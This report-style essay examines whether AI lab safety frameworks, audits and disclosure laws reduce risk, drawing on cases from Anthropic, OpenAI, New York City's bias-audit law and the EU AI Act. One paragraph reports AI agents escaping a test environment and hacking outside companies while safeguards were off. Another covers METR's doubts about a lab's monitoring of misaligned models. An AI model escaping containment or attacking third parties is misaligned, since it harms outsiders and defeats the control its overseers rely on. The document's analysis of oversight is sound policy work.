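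The stock market listing changed the balance of power between Anthropic's founders and its trust. From the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that a special class of shares would let the founders largely run the company. Together with employees, they could overrule the trust, which would gain control only after enough founders had left. The trust has chosen directors and gained some powers over outside review, but no public case shows it stopping a release. It also could not veto the February rewrite, because the policy requires the board only to consult the trust about changes.

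### Safety scores that rise with capability

A lab can also keep its promise to test for safety but measure the wrong thing. Safetywashing means presenting general gains in AI capability as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to detect this. The paper used principal component analysis to combine many models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. It then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

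Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. A lab could therefore report progress on truthfulness just by building a larger model. Other benchmarks, including some for bias, showed little or no correlation with capability. More capable models were more dangerous on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons.

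A high correlation means that the score can't show that any safety work succeeded, though the test can still be useful, because a model that knows more may really mislead people less often. In 2025 several of the same researchers followed up with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by first finding out what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. In the same year Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare results, so some reported gains may be noise. The problem with safety scores looks fixable, but only if labs report measures that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

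### When labs held back

The frameworks have sometimes changed what labs did. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached its policy's threshold for help with weapons, so it switched on the stricter safeguards the policy required, including filters on dangerous biological questions. OpenAI did much the same two months later with its ChatGPT agent. Such filters cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate users, so a lab interested only in appearances would have had reason to wait for proof that its model had reached the threshold.

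Labs have restricted releases too. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The Responsible Scaling Policy probably had little to do with this decision, because Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations two months earlier. However, a separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law did cover them. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Anthropic said the pause would last until its filters against misuse improved.

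Safeguards on released models do not protect against the same models inside the lab. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) described two failures made public in July 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while safeguards were "intentionally not enabled". Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring used on public versions. Testers have a good reason to turn safeguards off, which is to find out what a model can do at its worst, but safety then depends entirely on keeping the model contained.

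Outsiders can now see more of such work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says legislation should include embedded evaluators. For now the labs grant this access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

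METR's review of October 20, 2026 suggests that such access is worth having. Anthropic had argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, partly because its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and partly because its safeguards would probably catch much of the harm. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If METR is right, the main reason the risk was low will weaken as models become more capable.

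The clearest sacrifice so far came on November 30, when Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model until January (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, 2026). The delay was at least six weeks, and Amodei said it was to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic was under heavy competitive pressure, and its published policy did not clearly require the delay.

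The effect on risk may be much smaller than the cost to the company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continued during those weeks. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be well off. It also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. The value of the delay depends largely on whether the next model starts training with better security and alignment work than it would have had in November.

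## Do required audits, disclosures and documentation reduce risk?

Legal duties could reduce compliance theater because a company can't rewrite a law as it can its own pledge. But most AI laws require companies only to test a system, write down the results and publish some of them, not to ensure that the system causes no harm.

### How law can reward the look of compliance

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power described how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors could not watch every operation or lecture, so they checked whether the organization had a system for controlling quality. He argued that this gave organizations a reason to build systems that were easy to audit, and that the audits mainly reassured outsiders. An auditor who confirms that an AI lab has a testing procedure, without rerunning any tests, is doing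 much the same kind of audit. Power relied more on interpretation than on measurement, and acknowledged in *The Audit Society: Second Thoughts* (2000) that his argument needed more evidence.

Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity explains how courts, too, can come to be reassured by compliance procedures. The process starts with a vague law, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as what the law required. Judges began to mention these structures in their opinions, then treated them as relevant evidence, and finally deferred to them, inferring fair treatment from their existence without asking whether they worked.

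Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment-discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. Judges' deference to employers' procedures grew significantly over the period. It was most likely when the worker had little power or the judge had to rule on something hard to observe. Both conditions would often apply to a job applicant challenging an algorithm. The study coded judges' reasoning, so it can't show how many of the procedures were useless.

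In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) extended the theory to data protection, using interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance products. Waldman argued that "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" were passing for adherence to privacy law. Interviews are good evidence of how companies understand a law, but researchers would have to compare outcomes to show that the paperwork fails to protect anyone.

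*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared the effects of diversity programs at 708 private workplaces. The study was possible because employers had to file workforce reports with the federal government. It combined reports from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of which programs each employer had adopted and when. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did the least to bring white women, Black women and Black men into management. Making particular people responsible did the most. After an employer set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a Black woman rose by about 27 percent, and diversity training also worked better. Employers that set up committees may already have been more committed to diversity, though following the same workplaces over time removes some of that problem. Compliance structures differ a lot in their effects, and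 one sign of a useful one is that someone is responsible for the result.

### New York City's bias audits

The best-studied AI audit law is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced since July 2023. According to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use one of these tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has made information about the audit public and notified candidates. The auditor must be independent.

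The audit's main result is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with the law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

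For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents at 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Only 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. The roughly 95 percent without an audit report did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Employers judge this for themselves and need not tell anyone what they decided. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure breaks the law or is allowed by it.

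Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that, according to people in the audit industry, many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A low ratio is legal under Local Law 144, but it could help a plaintiff in a federal discrimination case, which may cost the employer far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day. These accounts are the best evidence of bad faith in the New York case, but they come from interviews with only 16 people, so they can't show how common withholding audits is.

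*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier study's nine in 386, because it counts audits rather than ratios. The reports in the earlier study held about 30 ratios each, so many reports will contain a low ratio even if low ratios are rare.

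Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 50 more women had applied in the example above without giving their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150 and their impact ratio about 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to each group in turn and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest. Some auditors had no real applicants to study. The law permits test data when real records are too few, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator, so its result showed nothing about how the tool treats people.

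Auditors may also pool data from different jobs and employers, which can hide discrimination in any one of them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened from 2018 to 2022, before the law took effect. Overall, the algorithms recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold. But 10.6 percent of the individual positions with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About 60 percent of applicants had not reported their race, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

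### Audit-washing and weak enforcement

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) warned of audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look accountable. They argued that an audit means little unless the public knows who did it, what they examined, why, and by what standard. Local Law 144 specifies the calculation but leaves much of the rest open, and companies have made large claims based on their audits. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not appear to include even the number of applicants in each group.

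DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. City staff reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city's low count of violations is therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

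According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more money, more staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. The city's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement should get more audits posted, but it won't make a random test informative.

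The law has still changed some behavior. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City but kept using them elsewhere. Whether applicants were better off depends on how biased the human recruiters were, which the law does not require anyone to measure.

### What the EU AI Act asks companies to write down

The European Union's AI Act goes further than New York's law because it requires companies to manage risks as well as report on them. Its strictest duties for products on the market apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The company that provides such a system must prepare technical documentation on the system's design, data, testing and human oversight, and keep it for ten years. For most of these uses, the company also assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. Some biometric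 systems need an outside assessor, as does AI in products that already required one, such as many medical devices.

A provider can also declare that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. This resembles the discretion that produced null compliance in New York, but the provider must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, so a regulator at least knows that someone has claimed the exemption. The provider also cannot claim the exemption for a system that profiles people, so most tools that rank job applicants do not qualify.

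The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force, so there is no record of whether the paperwork they require prevents harm. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document those models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026.

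Edelman's theory gives a reason to worry about the EU AI Act. The Act's requirements are broad, so European standards bodies are writing detailed technical standards, with many company experts on the committees. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Judges took decades to start deferring to employers' own procedures, but the Act includes deference from the start. That deference may still be justified if the standards turn out to be demanding.

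The main defense of documentation is that it makes later enforcement possible. Few regulators can inspect every system before release, but they can demand the file after something goes wrong, and a company that wrote down a known flaw will struggle to claim ignorance. Andrew Selbst argued in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that required assessments can push companies to consider harms early and can teach regulators how the industry works, even if compliance is only partial. The diversity research also supports keeping records, since those that employers filed with the government later showed which of their programs had failed. But somebody has to read the records competently, and New York City's reviewers missed at least 16 potential problems that were already public.

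### When the law requires a safety framework

Some laws now apply the same approach to frontier labs. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for the most capable models agree to give their frameworks to the Commission, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps manage the risk.

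California's law directly addresses policy–practice decoupling by making it illegal for a lab to ignore its own framework. It does much less to prevent weak frameworks. A lab must describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but it chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. It can also loosen them later if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Because a lab can be penalized for breaking its commitments, a cautious one also has a reason to commit to less.

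In an early dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Without the law, this would have been an argument about a broken promise, but now someone with legal authority can decide what the framework required.

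### What outsiders can learn from disclosure

Publishing information helps only if someone can understand it and act on it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued this in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of using transparency to hold algorithms accountable. For example, a company can bury the important facts in a mass of documents, or reveal a harm to people who have no power to stop it. The New York students ran into both problems. They had trouble telling bias audits apart from privacy notices and diversity statements, and none of the reports they found explained enough for an applicant to make a decision.

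*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tried to make disclosure more useful by proposing model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for, what it is not for, and how well it performs for different groups of people. A buyer could then see, for example, that a face-analysis model makes more errors on darker-skinned women, which an average score would hide. But developers often leave out the parts that matter most for safety. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

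The largest developers have also become less open by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models' data, computing power, risks and effects. The average fell from 58 in May 2024 to about 41 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Between those dates, the researchers changed which companies they scored and made the criteria harder, so the drop overstates the decline in openness. The index also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well by thoroughly describing a dangerous model.

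### Proposals for auditing frontier labs

Auditors can check what a company would not publish. Raji, Xu and colleagues argued in *Outsider Oversight* that AI policy had neglected lessons from other fields. One of the best comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported false readings just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to about half of the factories in their sample. A central fund paid these auditors, and inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The new auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered most, but it is strong evidence that audits can reduce harm when the auditor does not depend on the company.

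*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to AI labs' confidential information so that they can check the labs' safety claims against it. Auditors would examine the whole company rather than a single model, so audits would also cover risks from models that a lab uses internally and has not released. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, from a short review in which auditors take much of the lab's information on trust to continuous checks designed to work even if the lab tries to deceive them. Readers would know from an audit's level how much it could have missed, which they cannot know from a New York bias audit.

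Such audits would be much more intrusive than the paperwork that laws require today, and the higher levels depend on verification methods that do not exist yet. The audits also need agreed standards for what counts as safe enough. Without those standards, auditors could confirm only that a lab had described its risks accurately. If labs hired and paid their own auditors, they would recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A regulator could assign the auditors and collect the fees, but it would need technical staff who could recheck the auditors' work.
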